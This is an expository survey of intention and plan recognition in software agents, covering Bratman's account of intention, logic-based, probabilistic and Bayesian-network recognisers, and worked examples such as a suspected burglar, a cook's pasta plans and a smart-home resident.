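# Intention recognition in software agents and its use in decision making and security monitoring

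## What intention recognition is

Intention recognition means inferring what an agent is trying to achieve from its observed actions. The agent may be a person or a program, and in most of the research the observer is a program. *State-of-the-Art of Intention Recognition and its use in Decision Making*, a survey of the field by Han and Pereira, lists uses that include story understanding, traffic monitoring, help for elderly people at home, and military work.

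People make the same inference all the time. Suppose a man stands across the road from a house at eleven at night. He watches the windows for twenty minutes, crosses over, tries the latch of the side gate and goes back to where he was. A neighbour who sees this will probably suspect burglary, but the man's movements would also fit waiting for a friend who lives there and isn't answering the phone, looking for a lost cat, or working as a private detective.

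To get any further, the neighbour needs things that are not in the scene, starting with a list of candidate intentions. If it never occurs to the neighbour that people look for cats at night, watching for longer won't produce that answer. The neighbour also needs to know how people carry out each intention. For example, a burglar wants to find out whether anyone is at home, while someone waiting for a friend will eventually ring the bell. Programs often keep such knowledge in a plan library, a collection of known ways to achieve each candidate intention, although some instead work out the possible plans from a description of what each action does. Since several candidates will often still fit what the neighbour has seen, the neighbour also needs some way to rank them.

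An observer who saw every action would still need these additions. Kautz (1991), in *A Formal Theory of Plan Recognition and its Implementation*, gives the example of someone who gets a gun and then goes to a bank. Those are all the steps of a bank robbery in Kautz's small plan library, but robbery does not follow, because the person may be going on a hunting trip and stopping to cash a cheque on the way. To conclude that it is a robbery, the observer must assume that the library includes every relevant plan and that both acts belong to the same one.

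### Activities, goals and plans

Activity recognition labels raw data from cameras, accelerometers, GPS receivers and similar sensors with the names of what an agent is doing, such as "a man tries the latch of a gate". The 2021 review *Activity, Plan, and Goal Recognition* separates it from goal recognition, which starts from the labelled actions and infers the goal that best explains them, or several goals with a probability for each. Unlike activity recognition, goal recognition therefore concerns the future. Plan recognition infers both the goal and the sequence of steps, past and future, by which the agent pursues it.

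In practice, whether something counts as an action or a goal depends on what the observer has seen and wants to know. Going to the bakery is a goal if the observer has seen someone open the front door, but an action if the question is whether that person wants bread, which may in turn be a step towards lunch. The man at the gate may want to get into the garden, get into the house, or pay off a debt. A list of candidate intentions determines which of these levels the observer considers. Labels for movements also don't translate neatly into labels for goals. A raised leg can be part of a ballet or a fight, the review points out, and a person who wants something from a high shelf may stand on tiptoe or climb on a chair.

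How much an observer should try to infer depends on how the inference will be used. Han and Pereira note that designers of software assistants often settle for recognising only the goal, because a full plan takes longer to recognise and the assistant has to be quick. A neighbour deciding whether to call the police can likewise settle for the goal, but a police officer choosing which door to guard needs the plan.

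Researchers don't all use these terms the same way. Han and Pereira treat "goal recognition" as another name for intention recognition, and most papers from planning research use it for the same task. Some researchers avoid the word "intention" because its definition varies between fields. In language software, "intent recognition" usually has the narrower meaning of classifying what a user wants from a single sentence.

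### Intention as commitment

The word "intention" is still worth keeping, because a man may want his neighbour's paintings for years and never intend to take them. An intention here is a goal that the agent has settled on and is acting to achieve. Han and Pereira, like many designers of software agents, follow the philosopher Michael Bratman on what "settled on" means. His book *Intention, Plans, and Practical Reason* (1987) treats intentions as elements of partial plans.

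The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy distinguishes three forms of intention: an intention for the future, the intention with which someone acts, and intentional action. For example, a man who tries the latch on a gate does so intentionally. He may be doing it with the intention of finding out whether the gate opens, and he may intend to come back on Friday. A neighbour can see him try the latch but can't see either of these further intentions.

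Bratman begins by asking why people form intentions for the future when they could decide each matter as it arose. One reason is that deliberation takes time, which is often short when people need to act. People also need to coordinate their own activities and coordinate with one another. Bratman's example is a decision to fly home to San Francisco on Sunday evening. The decision creates a new problem, how to get to the airport, and the traveller's other plans limit the solutions. A traveller who has arranged to meet an old friend that afternoon can't take the afternoon limousine.

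None of this would work if the traveller reopened the decision every hour. Bratman argues in *Planning and the Stability of Intention* (1992) that people by default do not reconsider what they have settled, though no intention is irrevocable. They have to reconsider if they come to believe that the intended act is impossible, but another reason in its favour normally gives them no cause to. Other cases are less clear. Someone who has chosen the theatre over a piano concert may find at the door that the tickets cost more than expected, or learn on the way that a string quartet is also playing. Reconsidering takes time and can upset other arrangements, so it may be reasonable to see the play even if a fresh look at the options would have favoured the quartet. Whether people reconsider in such cases is mostly a matter of habit.

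*Plans and Resource-Bounded Practical Reasoning* (Bratman, Israel and Pollack, 1988) applied the idea to the design of artificial agents. In this design, a filter discards any option that conflicts with the agent's existing plans, unless the option meets an override condition. An override that is too sensitive makes the agent reconsider at every surprise, so its plans no longer save it any work, while one that is not sensitive enough lets the agent continue through changes that should make it stop.

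Stable intentions help an observer. If people did not stick to their intentions, what a man does at eleven would be a poor guide to what he will do at midnight. The requirement that plans be consistent also helps, because the observer can rule out combinations of intentions that the agent could not expect to carry out together.

It is hard to recognise when an agent has revised its intentions. If a light comes on upstairs, the man may give up his plan but go on standing there for some minutes exactly as before, or he may see the light and carry on with the plan. Which he does depends on what he now believes and how readily he reconsiders, and the neighbour can see neither. Han and Pereira conclude that no observer can deal with changed or abandoned intentions from actions alone. It must also represent the reasons for the intention and the changes in the surroundings that might remove those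 reasons. At the time of their survey, they knew of only one earlier system that addressed abandonment. Its designers had tested it on three intentions and measured only how accurately it detected that an agent had given up, not whether this improved intention recognition.

Partial plans raise a further difficulty, because people often choose a goal before deciding how to achieve it. A burglar may have chosen a house but not which window to enter through. A program that can only match complete plans cannot recognise his intention at this stage, because he does not yet have a complete plan.

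### Whether the observed agent wants to be understood

The same action can be good or poor evidence of an agent's intention, depending on the agent's attitude to the observer. In keyhole recognition, the agent does not know or does not care that anyone is watching. Kautz took the term from 1981 work by Cohen, Perrault and Allen. He restricted his theory to keyhole recognition in which the agent makes no mistakes and the observer has complete knowledge of the possible plans.

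Conversation is different, because speakers generally want their hearers to understand their intentions and choose their words to help them do so. Researchers call this intended recognition. Blaylock (2001), in *Retroactive Recognition of Interleaved Plans for Natural Language Dialogue*, gives the example of someone asking a robot whether it has a watch. If the speaker has just glanced at a bare wrist, the robot should tell the time. If two friends are arguing about what sort of watch robots wear, it should name the make. If the speaker is trapped with the robot in a burning room and is collecting parts for an escape device, it can just answer "yes". Each answer would be rude or absurd in the other two settings. The speaker's cooperation narrows the possible intentions, but the hearer still needs the context to identify the right one.

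Some agents do not want their intentions recognized. Blaylock remarked in 2001 that very little research had dealt with such agents. In *Probabilistic Plan Recognition for Hostile Agents*, Geib and Goldman (2001) addressed the problem using the example of computer intruders, and observed that most earlier work had assumed that the observer sees every action. When an agent hides its actions, the observer cannot treat the lack of a report as a sign that nothing happened, and has to consider sequences that include unseen steps. A hostile agent may also act purely to mislead, as when a burglar carries a dog lead to pass as a dog walker.

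These situations are easier to tell apart in theory than in practice. Whether the man at the gate minds being watched depends largely on why he is there, which is what the neighbour is trying to find out. The neighbour therefore cannot always determine whether the man minds being watched before starting to work out his intention.

### Ranking the candidates

The standard rule for revising a probability in the light of evidence is Bayes' rule. For an intention I and observations O it reads:

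P(I | O) = P(O | I) × P(I) / P(O)

P(I) is the prior, the probability of the intention before the observer considers the observations. P(O | I) is the probability that an agent with that intention would behave in the observed way. P(O) is the total probability of that behaviour over all the candidate intentions, each weighted by its prior. The result, P(I | O), is the posterior.

Take two candidates, burglary and waiting for a friend, and some invented figures. Of 10,000 people who linger outside houses at night, 100 mean to burgle them and 9,900 are waiting for someone. Four in five of the burglars would watch the windows for twenty minutes, which makes 80 people. Only one in twenty of the others would do so, but that makes 495. A person who watches the windows is therefore a burglar with probability 80/575, about 14 per cent, even though burglars are sixteen times as likely to behave in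 this way. Now the man tries the latch. If half of the 80 burglars would do that and one in fifty of the 495 others, about 40 burglars and 10 others remain, and the posterior rises to 80 per cent. (This supposes that, within each group, those who watch the windows are neither more nor less likely than the rest to try the latch.)

The result depends heavily on the first figure, the base rate, which is how common the intention is in the population observed. If only 10 of the 10,000 were burglars, the same two observations would give a posterior of about 29 per cent. The calculation also leaves out any intention missing from the list. If some of the 10,000 are looking for cats, and nearly all of those try gates, then 80 per cent is too high, and the arithmetic will not show it. The figures for behaviour also change when the agent is hostile, since a burglar who knows that neighbours notice people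 watching windows will watch from somewhere else.

### How the field developed

Planners and logic programs recur in the history of intention recognition. A planner is a program that takes a starting situation, a goal and a model of the available actions, and computes a course of action that leads to the goal. Geffner (2011), in *Planning and Plan Recognition*, contrasts this with programming the behaviour by hand and with learning it from experience. A logic program is a set of facts and if-then rules from which a computer derives conclusions. In one of Han and Pereira's examples, a rule stops a home assistant from suggesting coffee to an elderly person with high blood pressure.

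Intention recognition began partly as psychology. In *The plan recognition problem*, Schmidt, Sridharan and Goodson (1978) presented BELIEVER, a computer system that embodied a theory of how people understand the actions of others. In Blaylock's account of the experiments behind it, people read a series of actions and paused at intervals to say what the actor was trying to do. They gave a single answer even when the evidence was ambiguous, kept it vague if necessary ("John is getting something to eat"), and replaced it when later actions contradicted it. Most programs since then have instead started with many hypotheses and discarded them as evidence comes in. In 1986 Henry Kautz and James Allen defined the task as finding the smallest set of top-level actions that would explain everything observed. Geib and Goldman judged that this definition framed almost all later work. It provided no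 way to prefer a common plan to a rare one when both explained the actions equally simply. Eugene Charniak and Robert Goldman argued in 1993 that Bayesian inference provides a way, and Kautz had by then acknowledged this as a major strength of the probabilistic approach. In *Plan Recognition as Planning*, Ramírez and Geffner (2009) did away with the plan library. They used planning algorithms to test each candidate goal, and counted a goal as an explanation if some optimal plan for it would also produce the observed actions.

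Researchers still disagree about how a program should infer an agent's intention from its actions. Those who favour logic want the program to search for an intention whose plan explains the actions, using rules that a person can read and check. Others argue that several intentions will nearly always explain the actions, so the program has to weigh them by probability. Those who favour planning assume that agents act more or less efficiently, so the program should look for the goal that the observed actions would serve with little or no wasted effort. A fourth group wants the program to learn the connection between actions and intentions from records of past behaviour, so that nobody has to write the plans down. Sceptics doubt all four approaches. They argue that any series of actions is compatible with many intentions, and that the choice among them comes from the observer's own assumptions.

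## Finding an intention that explains the actions, using logic

The logical approach treats an intention as a hypothesis that could explain an agent's actions. If a man at the gate of a house watches the windows and tries the latch, an observer who knows how burglars work can suppose that he means to burgle the house, then check whether those actions would follow from that intention. If they would, the intention explains them. Doctors reason in much the same way from symptoms to a disease, and Kautz noted that his plan recognition method could also represent a diagnosis problem, with diseases in place of plans and symptoms in place of actions.

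The best argument for this approach is that people can trace how the observer reached its conclusion. For example, a program in an elderly woman's flat might remind her to take a pill with dinner whenever it infers that she intends to eat. Smith, Belle and Petrick (2022), in *Intention Recognition With ProbLog*, ask who would be liable if the program kept inferring dinner at the wrong time and she came to harm. Answering that requires finding out why the program made the wrong inference. A logical program bases its conclusions on particular rules and observations, so an engineer can check them for the faulty one.

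The rules don't depend on records of past behaviour. For example, someone can write down that a kettle heats water without collecting data on how people use kettles. Sadri points out in *Logic-Based Approaches to Intention Recognition* that much of this knowledge is also useful for planning, since a planner needs a theory of which actions have which effects, and logicians have produced many such theories.

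### Covering the actions with the fewest plans

Kautz and Allen's method starts from a hierarchy of plans linked in two ways. A plan can be a kind of another plan, as making spaghetti is a kind of making noodles, or a step in one, as boiling is a step in making a pasta dish. The plans at the top are not steps in any larger plan.

The hierarchy alone only supports inference from a plan to its steps. Someone cooking spaghetti marinara will make marinara sauce, but nothing about the dish follows from making the sauce. The observer therefore assumes that the hierarchy is complete, meaning that every step is part of some plan and that the hierarchy lists every plan containing that step. Someone making marinara sauce must then be making one of the listed dishes that use it. The observer also assumes that the listed kinds of a thing are the only kinds, so a sauce that is neither Alfredo nor pesto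 must be marinara. Finally, the observer assumes that two kinds do not overlap unless the hierarchy contains something that belongs to both.

Kautz's cooking example comes down to three plans and two observations:

| Plan | Makes spaghetti | Makes marinara sauce |
|---|---|---|
| Spaghetti marinara | yes | yes |
| Spaghetti pesto | yes | no |
| Chicken marinara | no | yes |

The observer first sees the cook making spaghetti, which could be part of spaghetti marinara or spaghetti pesto. The cook then makes marinara sauce, which could be part of spaghetti marinara or chicken marinara. The cook could still be making two dishes, spaghetti pesto for one guest and chicken marinara for another. To choose between these explanations, the observer assumes the fewest top-level plans that account for both actions. Only spaghetti marinara explains both on its own, so the observer concludes that the cook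 is making that dish.

The observer can withdraw this last assumption. If it learns that nobody is having spaghetti marinara tonight, no single plan explains both observations, so it concludes that the cook has two plans, to make spaghetti pesto and to make chicken marinara.

Kautz also applied the method to a computer user who types three commands: copy the file "foo" to "bar", copy "jack" to "sprat", delete "foo". In this hierarchy, a copy is the first step in either renaming a file (copy it, then delete the original) or modifying one (copy it as a backup, edit the original, delete the backup). Each plan includes only one copy, so the user must be carrying out at least two plans. Deleting "foo" removes the original of the first copy, so the first plan is a renaming. The second plan could still be to rename "jack" or to modify it.

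When several explanations tie for simplest, the observer concludes only what they have in common, which can be enough to act on. For example, a kitchen robot that has seen a cook make noodles doesn't know which pasta dish is coming, but it can put the water on because every pasta dish in the hierarchy requires boiling.

### Supposing an intention in a logic program

Kautz and Allen's observer deduces its conclusion from assumptions about the hierarchy. Most other logical systems use abduction, reasoning from an observation to a hypothesis that would explain it. In *An Approach to Ontology-based Intention Recognition using State Representations*, Schlenoff, Foufou and Balakirsky give the example of a wet lawn, from which one may guess that it has rained, though a sprinkler would explain it just as well.

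An abductive logic program consists of if-then rules P, a set A of abducibles (statements the program may assume without proof), and integrity constraints, which rule out combinations of statements that cannot be true together. To explain an observation O, the program searches for a set of assumptions Δ, drawn from A, such that O follows from P and Δ together and no constraint is violated. Rules may also use default negation, which means that "not p" holds whenever the program cannot derive p.

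The program below adapts a scenario from Sadri's *Intention Recognition with Event Calculus Graphs and Weight of Evidence* (2011). John is boiling water, and he may want to make tea or unblock the drain. The sign ":-" means "if".

```
boils_water :- intends_tea, not hot_water_ready.
boils_water :- intends_clear_drain, not hot_water_ready.
false :- intends_tea, knows_no_tea.
```

The abducibles are the two intentions, and the observation is that John boils water. By the first rule, John boils water if he intends to make tea and no hot water is ready. The intention can be assumed because it is an abducible, and the second condition holds because the program cannot derive that hot water is ready. The constraint is also satisfied, since nothing in the program implies that John knows there is no tea. Intending to make tea is therefore one explanation. The same steps applied to the second rule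 give the drain intention as another, and the program provides no basis for preferring either.

Now suppose John has looked in the cupboard and the tag readers in the kitchen show no tea there. The observer adds "knows_no_tea", so the tea explanation violates the constraint and only the drain explanation remains. If the observer instead adds that a full flask of hot water is on the counter, both rules fail and the program has no explanation for what John is doing.

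Default negation lets a program withdraw a conclusion when a new fact arrives. This suits intention recognition because the next action can always overturn the current guess. But default negation also treats a statement as false when the program cannot prove it, so if a sensor fails to report the flask, the program proceeds as if there were no flask.

Kautz had a different objection to abduction: an intention rarely implies the details of an action. An intention to buy food at a supermarket implies a trip to some supermarket, but not a walk to the A&P on Franklin Street. The observer can describe the action more vaguely, or it can make extra assumptions, such as that the shopper is walking, as long as something limits what it may assume. Hobbs and Stickel had assigned a cost to each assumption and searched for the lowest-cost explanation. When Kautz wrote in 1991, nobody had a principled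 way to set the costs or combine them.

### Reasoning from what actions change

The program above uses "boils_water" only as a label and doesn't describe what boiling does. The event calculus, which Robert Kowalski and Marek Sergot introduced in 1986, provides a way to describe the effects of actions. It is a logical language for actions, times and fluents, which are facts that can start or stop being true. Its rules specify which fluents an action starts, which it ends, and which must already be true before anyone can perform it.

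In Sadri's example, a person must be where the radio is to push its button. Pushing it starts the fluent "the radio is on" if the radio has a battery and is off, and ends that fluent if the radio is already on. Someone who pushes the button may therefore want music or quiet, and an observer that tracks the state of the radio can tell which.

Sadri's system WIREC (Weighted Intention Recognition based on Event Calculus) uses such rules in two ways. It first consults a profile of the observed agent. If John usually makes tea on cold afternoons and this is a cold afternoon, WIREC searches the plans in its library that fit the habit. If it has no profile, or if John's actions match none of those plans, it uses a second library that contains only single causes and effects. It starts from what John has just done and chains forward to the fluents this starts, the actions those fluents make possible,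 and the further fluents those actions would start. It builds pieces of a plan this way, following only possibilities that John's actions have opened up or brought nearer.

WIREC's library plans also record the purpose of each step. Suppose a plan has two early steps that serve only to make a later one possible. An observer who sees the later step but neither of the early ones need not rule out the plan, since the conditions they create may have held from the start.

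Each possible intention gets a weight of evidence between 0 and 1. In an example from Sadri, a result's weight is the average of the weights of its conditions. Doing action *a* makes action *b* possible, and *b* would bring about result *q* if condition *p* also held. Once the agent has done *a*, *q* has a weight of 1/2, because *b* is available but the agent has done nothing towards *p*. Result *q* is one of two things needed for a more distant result, which gets a weight of 1/4. Then the agent does something that makes *p* true, and the weights rise to 1 and 1/2. WIREC stops following a chain when its weight falls below a set threshold.

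These weights are not probabilities. In the example, *q* reaches a weight of 1 even though the agent has not yet done *b* and might never do it. Several results can also have a weight of 1 at the same time.

WIREC also distinguishes an agent's intended effects from side effects. Turning up the water thermostat produces hot water and a bigger heating bill, and WIREC records the bill but does not search for intentions it might serve. The designer has to mark these side effects by hand. Sadri tested a prototype on computer-generated action sequences, not in a real home, and found that constraints, the threshold and profiles reduced the search as expected. The design also assumes that the agent is rational, that all its actions succeed, and that the observer sees every action in order.

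### What different systems add

Sadri's survey covers eight systems, chosen for their variety of methods and uses. Two combine logic with probability. Logical systems differ most in what they require of an explanation besides consistency with the actions.

Some approaches add information about the actions themselves. Jarvis and colleagues, who studied terrorist activity, recorded how often each action occurs in ordinary life. People wash their hands often, so an observer can mostly disregard hand washing even when it is a step in a plan. Demolombe and Fernandez listed the actions that an intention excludes as well as those it involves. They used the situation calculus, a relative of the event calculus that describes how actions turn one situation into the next. Observing an excluded action can rule out an intention that would still seem possible from the list of involved actions alone. Mulder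 and Voorbraak worked with vague military reports. Their program can reason from a report that an aircraft has taken off from a particular carrier, without knowing which aircraft.

Schlenoff and colleagues proposed that the observer infer intentions from the state of the world instead of from actions. In their example, a robot helps a person assemble two kinds of cabinet from shared parts. With a camera, it is easier to establish that four wooden pegs are in four legs than to recognise the act of inserting a peg, and the state is the same however many people did the work. Both cabinets begin with the pegs, so the robot can tell them apart only when the legs are attached to a small or large base. The paper sets out initial ideas and reports no test.

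Sadri's survey covers only single agents. Rieffer-Champlin (2023), in *Team Plan Recognition*, reviewed logical methods for groups. These use a stricter form of covering the observations, in which the observer picks plans from a library so that each observed action belongs to exactly one of them. Two of the four library methods in the review work only if the observer sees everything the team does. Zhuo's 2019 method tolerates missing observations and gaps in the domain knowledge. It looks for the explanation that satisfies as many conditions as possible, rather than all of them, so it can return a wrong answer. The alternative is to generate plans with a planner instead of taking them from a library. Rieffer-Champlin found that this handles many more kinds of situation but tends to run out of time as the number of agents and possible actions grows.

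### Ties and missing plans

Checking for consistency isn't enough to identify the intention when several fit the actions equally well. Acciaro, D'Asaro and Rossi (2021), in *Predicting humans*, describe a kitchen where two cameras follow a person who takes water, pours it and then takes pasta. Making tomato pasta and making pesto pasta explain these actions equally well, and each is a single plan, so comparing the number of plans doesn't help. The intention becomes clear when the person picks up the pesto, which is too late for an assistant that was supposed to fetch the sauce.

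Even when one explanation has fewer plans than the others, it can be the wrong one. In the earlier example, a person gets a gun and goes to a bank. The fewest-plans rule selects robbery, which is one plan, over hunting and cashing a cheque, which are two. Some invented figures show how this can be a mistake. If one person in 200 goes hunting on a given day, one in 20 visits a bank, and the two are unrelated, then one in 4,000 does both. If one in a million robs a bank that day, the two-plan explanation is 250 times as common as the one-plan explanation.

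A gap in the library does more damage than a tie, because it produces false certainty. In Kautz's small cooking hierarchy, boiling occurs only as a step in making a pasta dish. An observer using this hierarchy who saw John boil water for tea would deduce that he was making pasta. Kautz suggested a catch-all category called Error for actions with no sensible purpose, but it wouldn't prevent this mistake, because John's action fits a plan in the hierarchy that isn't his own. Kautz acknowledged that his theory could not recognise unfamiliar plans. He argued that plan recognition is mainly about stereotyped behaviour, and that making sense of new plans is a form of learning. This defence is fair for a restricted setting, such as a set of computer commands, but much weaker for a kitchen.

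Logicians have several replies. The observer can rank explanations by more than the number of plans they involve. One common rule is to attach each new action to the plan the agent was pursuing most recently. Kautz observed that every earlier system had some version of this rule. It also reduces computation, because there can be as many as 2ⁿ ways to group n observations, but under the rule the number grows only in proportion to n. The observer can also use context. If John never drinks coffee, the observer can rule out coffee, and if he has just fetched a jar of pasta sauce, that is evidence for a meal. When the library has no suitable plan, a system like WIREC can fall back on reasoning about cause and effect. This makes gaps less likely, since it is easier to list the direct effects of an action than everything a person might use it for.

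These replies work to the extent that somebody has recorded the relevant facts. None of them selects an intention by consistency alone. WIREC's weights, for instance, mostly measure how much of a plan the agent has completed, and they don't reflect how common such plans are unless a profile supplies that information. Without one, a man who has completed half the steps towards a burglary and half the steps towards visiting a friend gets the same weight for both.

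### Putting probabilities on the rules

Another approach keeps the rules and attaches probabilities to them. ProbLog, an extension of the logic programming language Prolog, does this. For example, a program might have two clauses: someone is thirsty with probability 0.3, and a thirsty person wants a drink with probability 0.9. For the query "does this person want a drink?", ProbLog returns 0.27. It treats each clause with a probability as an independent toss of a weighted coin, and adds up the probabilities of all the outcomes in which the query succeeds.

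Smith and colleagues built a recogniser for a smart home out of such rules, which link circumstances, such as the time of day, to intentions, and intentions to actions. An earlier system by Pereira and Han did something similar in the language P-log. In Smith and colleagues' kitchen example, the resident, Tom, intends to prepare a meal with probability 0.8 at midday and 0.2 in the afternoon. An intention to prepare a meal leads him to open the fridge with probability 0.8, and an intention to have a cold drink does so with probability 0.7. Suppose also that he intends to have a cold drink with probability 0.6 at either time. If he opens the fridge in the afternoon, the probability that he intends to have a drink is about 0.88, and the probability that he intends to prepare a meal is about 0.34. At midday, the probabilities are about 0.68 for a drink and 0.89 for a meal. They add up to more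 than 1 because Tom may intend both. A purely logical program would not have ranked either intention above the other at either time.

Smith and colleagues tested a larger model with 8 possible intentions and 27 actions on 500 generated examples, and repeated the experiment three times. When the program received every action, it named the right intention 75 per cent of the time; random guessing would be right about 12 per cent of the time. Accuracy rose to 80 per cent with a tenth of the actions removed, which they could not explain, then fell to 73 per cent with 30 per cent removed and 62 per cent with half removed. The script that generated the examples also chose goals according to the time of day, so the test suited the model's design. They thought this accuracy might be enough for reminders to lock the door, but not where a mistake could hurt someone. Their program also assumes that all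 the actions serve one intention.

Acciaro and colleagues combined ProbLog with the event calculus to accumulate evidence over time, weighting each sighting by the confidence of the cameras' classifiers. In one run, a person was making breakfast, and breakfast remained the most probable intention throughout, even though the software detected an orange that wasn't there and the person later stopped to read the expiry date on a jar of pesto. These were a few controlled demonstrations with no systematic measure of accuracy, and one of them shows a weakness, which is that breakfast becomes more probable the longer the person handles the milk. Under one of the program's rules, taking milk gives breakfast a probability of 0.2, so four sightings in a row would raise it to about 0.59 if the program counts them as independent. But repeated sightings of someone holding the same carton are hardly separate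 pieces of evidence. The probabilities also never fall, because the designers wanted to allow for a person returning to an earlier intention, so the program cannot detect that someone has given up.

Both teams chose the probabilities for their rules by hand. Smith and colleagues suspected that this was the main limit on their accuracy, since residents differ in how much the heat or the hour affects what they want. They tried to have ProbLog learn the probabilities from examples, but its learning algorithm was too slow for the full model and succeeded only with single rules.

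## Weighing possible intentions with Bayesian networks

A purely logical observer can't choose between two intentions that explain the same actions equally well, which happens nearly all the time. Pynadath and Wellman (2013), in *Accounting for Context in Plan Recognition, with Application to Traffic Monitoring*, borrow an example from Charniak and Goldman in which Jack packs a bag and goes to the airport. He could be taking a trip or planning to bomb a plane. Either plan alone accounts for both actions, so counting plans doesn't help. People assume that Jack is taking a trip because trips are vastly more common than bombings. Supporters of the probabilistic view want a program to compare the probabilities of possible intentions every time, because an observer who has to act needs more than a list of possibilities. For example, the fact that Jack might be a bomber doesn't help an airport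 guard decide whether to stop him, since the same is true of everyone else in the queue.

Probability also explains why assuming the fewest plans often works. Suppose each plan has a probability of 1 in 100 and plans are unrelated. An explanation with one plan then has a prior of 1 in 100, and an explanation with two has a prior of 1 in 10,000. The rule fails when the single plan is much rarer than the others, as in the bank robbery example.

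### From a plan library to a network

A Bayesian network is a graph of variables in which arrows run from causes to effects. Each variable has a table that gives its probability under every setting of its direct causes, and a variable without causes has only a prior. The probability of any complete state of affairs is the product of one entry from each table:

P(X₁, …, Xₙ) = P(X₁ | causes of X₁) × … × P(Xₙ | causes of Xₙ)

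To find the posterior probability of an intention, a program sums this product over all states in which both the observations and the intention hold. It then divides the result by the product's sum over all states in which the observations hold.

Charniak and Goldman (1991), in *A Probabilistic Model of Plan Recognition*, proposed that a program build a Bayesian network from a knowledge base of facts about the world, then evaluate it to find the most probable plans. Their work was on understanding stories. For the sentence "Jack went to the liquor-store", the words are at the bottom of the network, the things and events they might refer to are above them, and a possible plan to buy liquor is at the top.

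A network that covered everything a character in a story might be doing would be far too large to evaluate. *Dynamic Construction of Belief Networks* (Goldman and Charniak, 2013), a paper from 1990, describes a program, Wimp3, that builds only the part it needs, one word at a time. When it reads a word, its rules add the word's possible meanings to the network, with an arrow from each meaning to the word. Wimp3 reasons from an effect to its possible causes, as in abduction, but stores the probabilities in the causal direction. It evaluates the part of the network that has changed, drops the hypotheses that are now too improbable, and looks for plans that would explain the rest. For example, "went" can mean "died", but not in a sentence about Jack going to a shop, so Wimp3 never looks for reasons why Jack might have died.

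How strongly a fact supports a plan also depends on how the observer learned it. In *Plan Recognition in Stories and in Life*, first presented in 1989, Charniak and Goldman (2013) point out that a reader who is told of a rope in a closet and then of a suicide will suspect a hanging. Someone who knew the same two facts about a real death would conclude much less, because a house contains many things unrelated to how a person died. The reader can infer more because an author chooses what to mention. If an author is *k* times as likely to mention an object that has a role in a plan as an object in general, then by Bayes' rule a mention makes it *k* times as likely that the object has such a role. Much the same applies to an observer who relies on a witness, since a witness also chooses what to report, but not to one who relies on a fixed camera.

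### Using the surroundings

The prior for a bombing is tiny for travellers in general, but it should be higher if the observer knows that Jack belongs to a terrorist organisation. Pynadath and Wellman's framework can represent this kind of knowledge. In the framework, an agent chooses a plan based on its beliefs, preferences and capabilities, and the plan leads to its actions. The surroundings affect the choice only through the agent's beliefs. A diplomat's presence on the plane has no effect on Jack's plans if he doesn't know about it, and if he wrongly believes that a diplomat is on board, the observer has to reason from that belief.

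In one application of the framework, an observer is driving in the middle lane of a three-lane motorway where drivers prefer to pass on the left. The observer sees the car behind move into the right-hand lane. Its driver may be passing on the right or just changing lanes.

| What the observer knows | Passing | Moving one lane right |
|---|---|---|
| The car behind has moved right | 0.35 | 0.64 |
| Also, a car on the observer's left blocks that side | 0.53 | 0.46 |
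| Also, there are no other cars nearby | 0.61 | 0.39 |

The other driver does the same thing in every row, but the most probable explanation changes once the observer considers the surrounding cars. A driver who can't pass on the left has a reason to pass on the right.

These figures come from a model of how drivers choose manoeuvres, not from records of real traffic, and the model assumes perfect sensors. They show that the network responds sensibly to context, but Pynadath and Wellman did not measure whether this makes its predictions more accurate.

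### Several plans at once, and steps that don't appear

People often work on several things at a time, and an observer can learn from what they fail to do. *A New Model of Plan Recognition* (Goldman, Geib and Miller, 2013; first published in 1999) argues that earlier systems handled both facts badly because they treated a plan as a fixed structure to match against the observations. Its model describes how an agent carries out its plans. The agent begins by choosing a set of goals and a method for each. At any moment it has some pending actions, the steps it can now take. It performs one, which may make further steps possible, and then picks again.

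The model needs the probability that the agent adopts each goal, chooses each method, and picks each pending action. The weight of an explanation is the product of the probabilities of the choices in it. To find the posterior probability of a goal, the program divides the total weight of the explanations that include the goal by the total weight of all explanations.

In one of their examples, plan *p* consists of actions *a*, *b* and *c*, in that order, and plan *q* consists of *a* followed by *d*. An observer who sees *a* has three equally likely explanations: the agent is pursuing *p*, *q* or both. Each plan appears in two of the three, so each has a posterior probability of 2/3. The agent then does *b*, which rules out *q* alone. An agent pursuing only *p* had to do *b* next, whereas one pursuing both plans was equally likely to do *d*. *p* alone is therefore twice as probable as both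 plans together, and the posterior of *q* falls to 1/3.

This changes if the observer is an assistant that does *b* on the agent's behalf. The assistant's own action is not evidence of what the agent wants, so the posterior of *p* stays at 2/3. A program that updated on its own action would mistake its help for evidence that it had guessed correctly.

The same reasoning applies to steps that don't appear. On an imaginary space station, a crew member opens a panel and starts a generator. This could be the whole of a plan to increase the power supply, or the first two steps of a plan to raise the oxygen level, which would end with starting the oxygen generator. Both goals have a posterior of 0.64. The crew member then checks the temperature and turns up the thermostat without starting the oxygen generator. The posterior for power rises to 0.83, and the posterior for oxygen falls to 0.31.

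Geib and Goldman developed the model into a general algorithm, which they described in full in 2009. It considers combinations of plans that could have produced the observed sequence and adds up their weights, without building a Bayesian network. According to Han and Pereira, it can handle interleaved plans, plans whose steps can come in more than one order, and actions the observer misses.

In the 1999 model, an agent chooses its goals at the start and never gives them up, so a missing step can only count as evidence that it never had the goal. But the crew member may have meant to raise the oxygen level and then changed plans. In 2003 Geib and Goldman built a separate model that could detect abandoned goals and then prompt the main recogniser to revise its conclusions. They tested this system on only three intentions.

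### Reasons, intentions and actions

An observer that tracks an agent's reasons is more likely to notice when the agent gives up an intention because the reason for it has gone. Pereira and Han therefore use a three-layer network in *Intention Recognition via Causal Bayes Networks plus Plan Generation*. The top layer contains reasons such as hunger, the middle layer contains the intentions they might lead to, and the bottom layer contains the actions those intentions might produce.

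Han and Pereira, in *Context-dependent Incremental Decision Making scrutinizing the Intentions of Others*, build this network from small fragments as actions arrive. One kind of fragment links a single intention to a single action. The other links an intention to all its possible reasons. When the program observes a new action, it does the following:

1. It selects the fragments that link the action to possible intentions and joins them together.
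2. It adds the reasons for each of those intentions and merges the result with the existing network.
3. It computes the posterior of every intention and removes those that are much less probable than the leading one. An intention can return if a later action suggests it.

Joining the fragments requires a rule, because each one gives the probability of the action under a single intention, and the agent may have several. Han and Pereira use the noisy-OR rule, an established method that Goldman and Charniak had also used in their story program. It treats each intention as a separate chance of producing the action, so the action fails to occur only if every one of these chances fails. If intention *i* alone would produce action A with probability qᵢ, then:

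P(A | the agent's intentions) = 1 − ∏ (1 − qᵢ)

The product covers only the intentions that the agent actually has.

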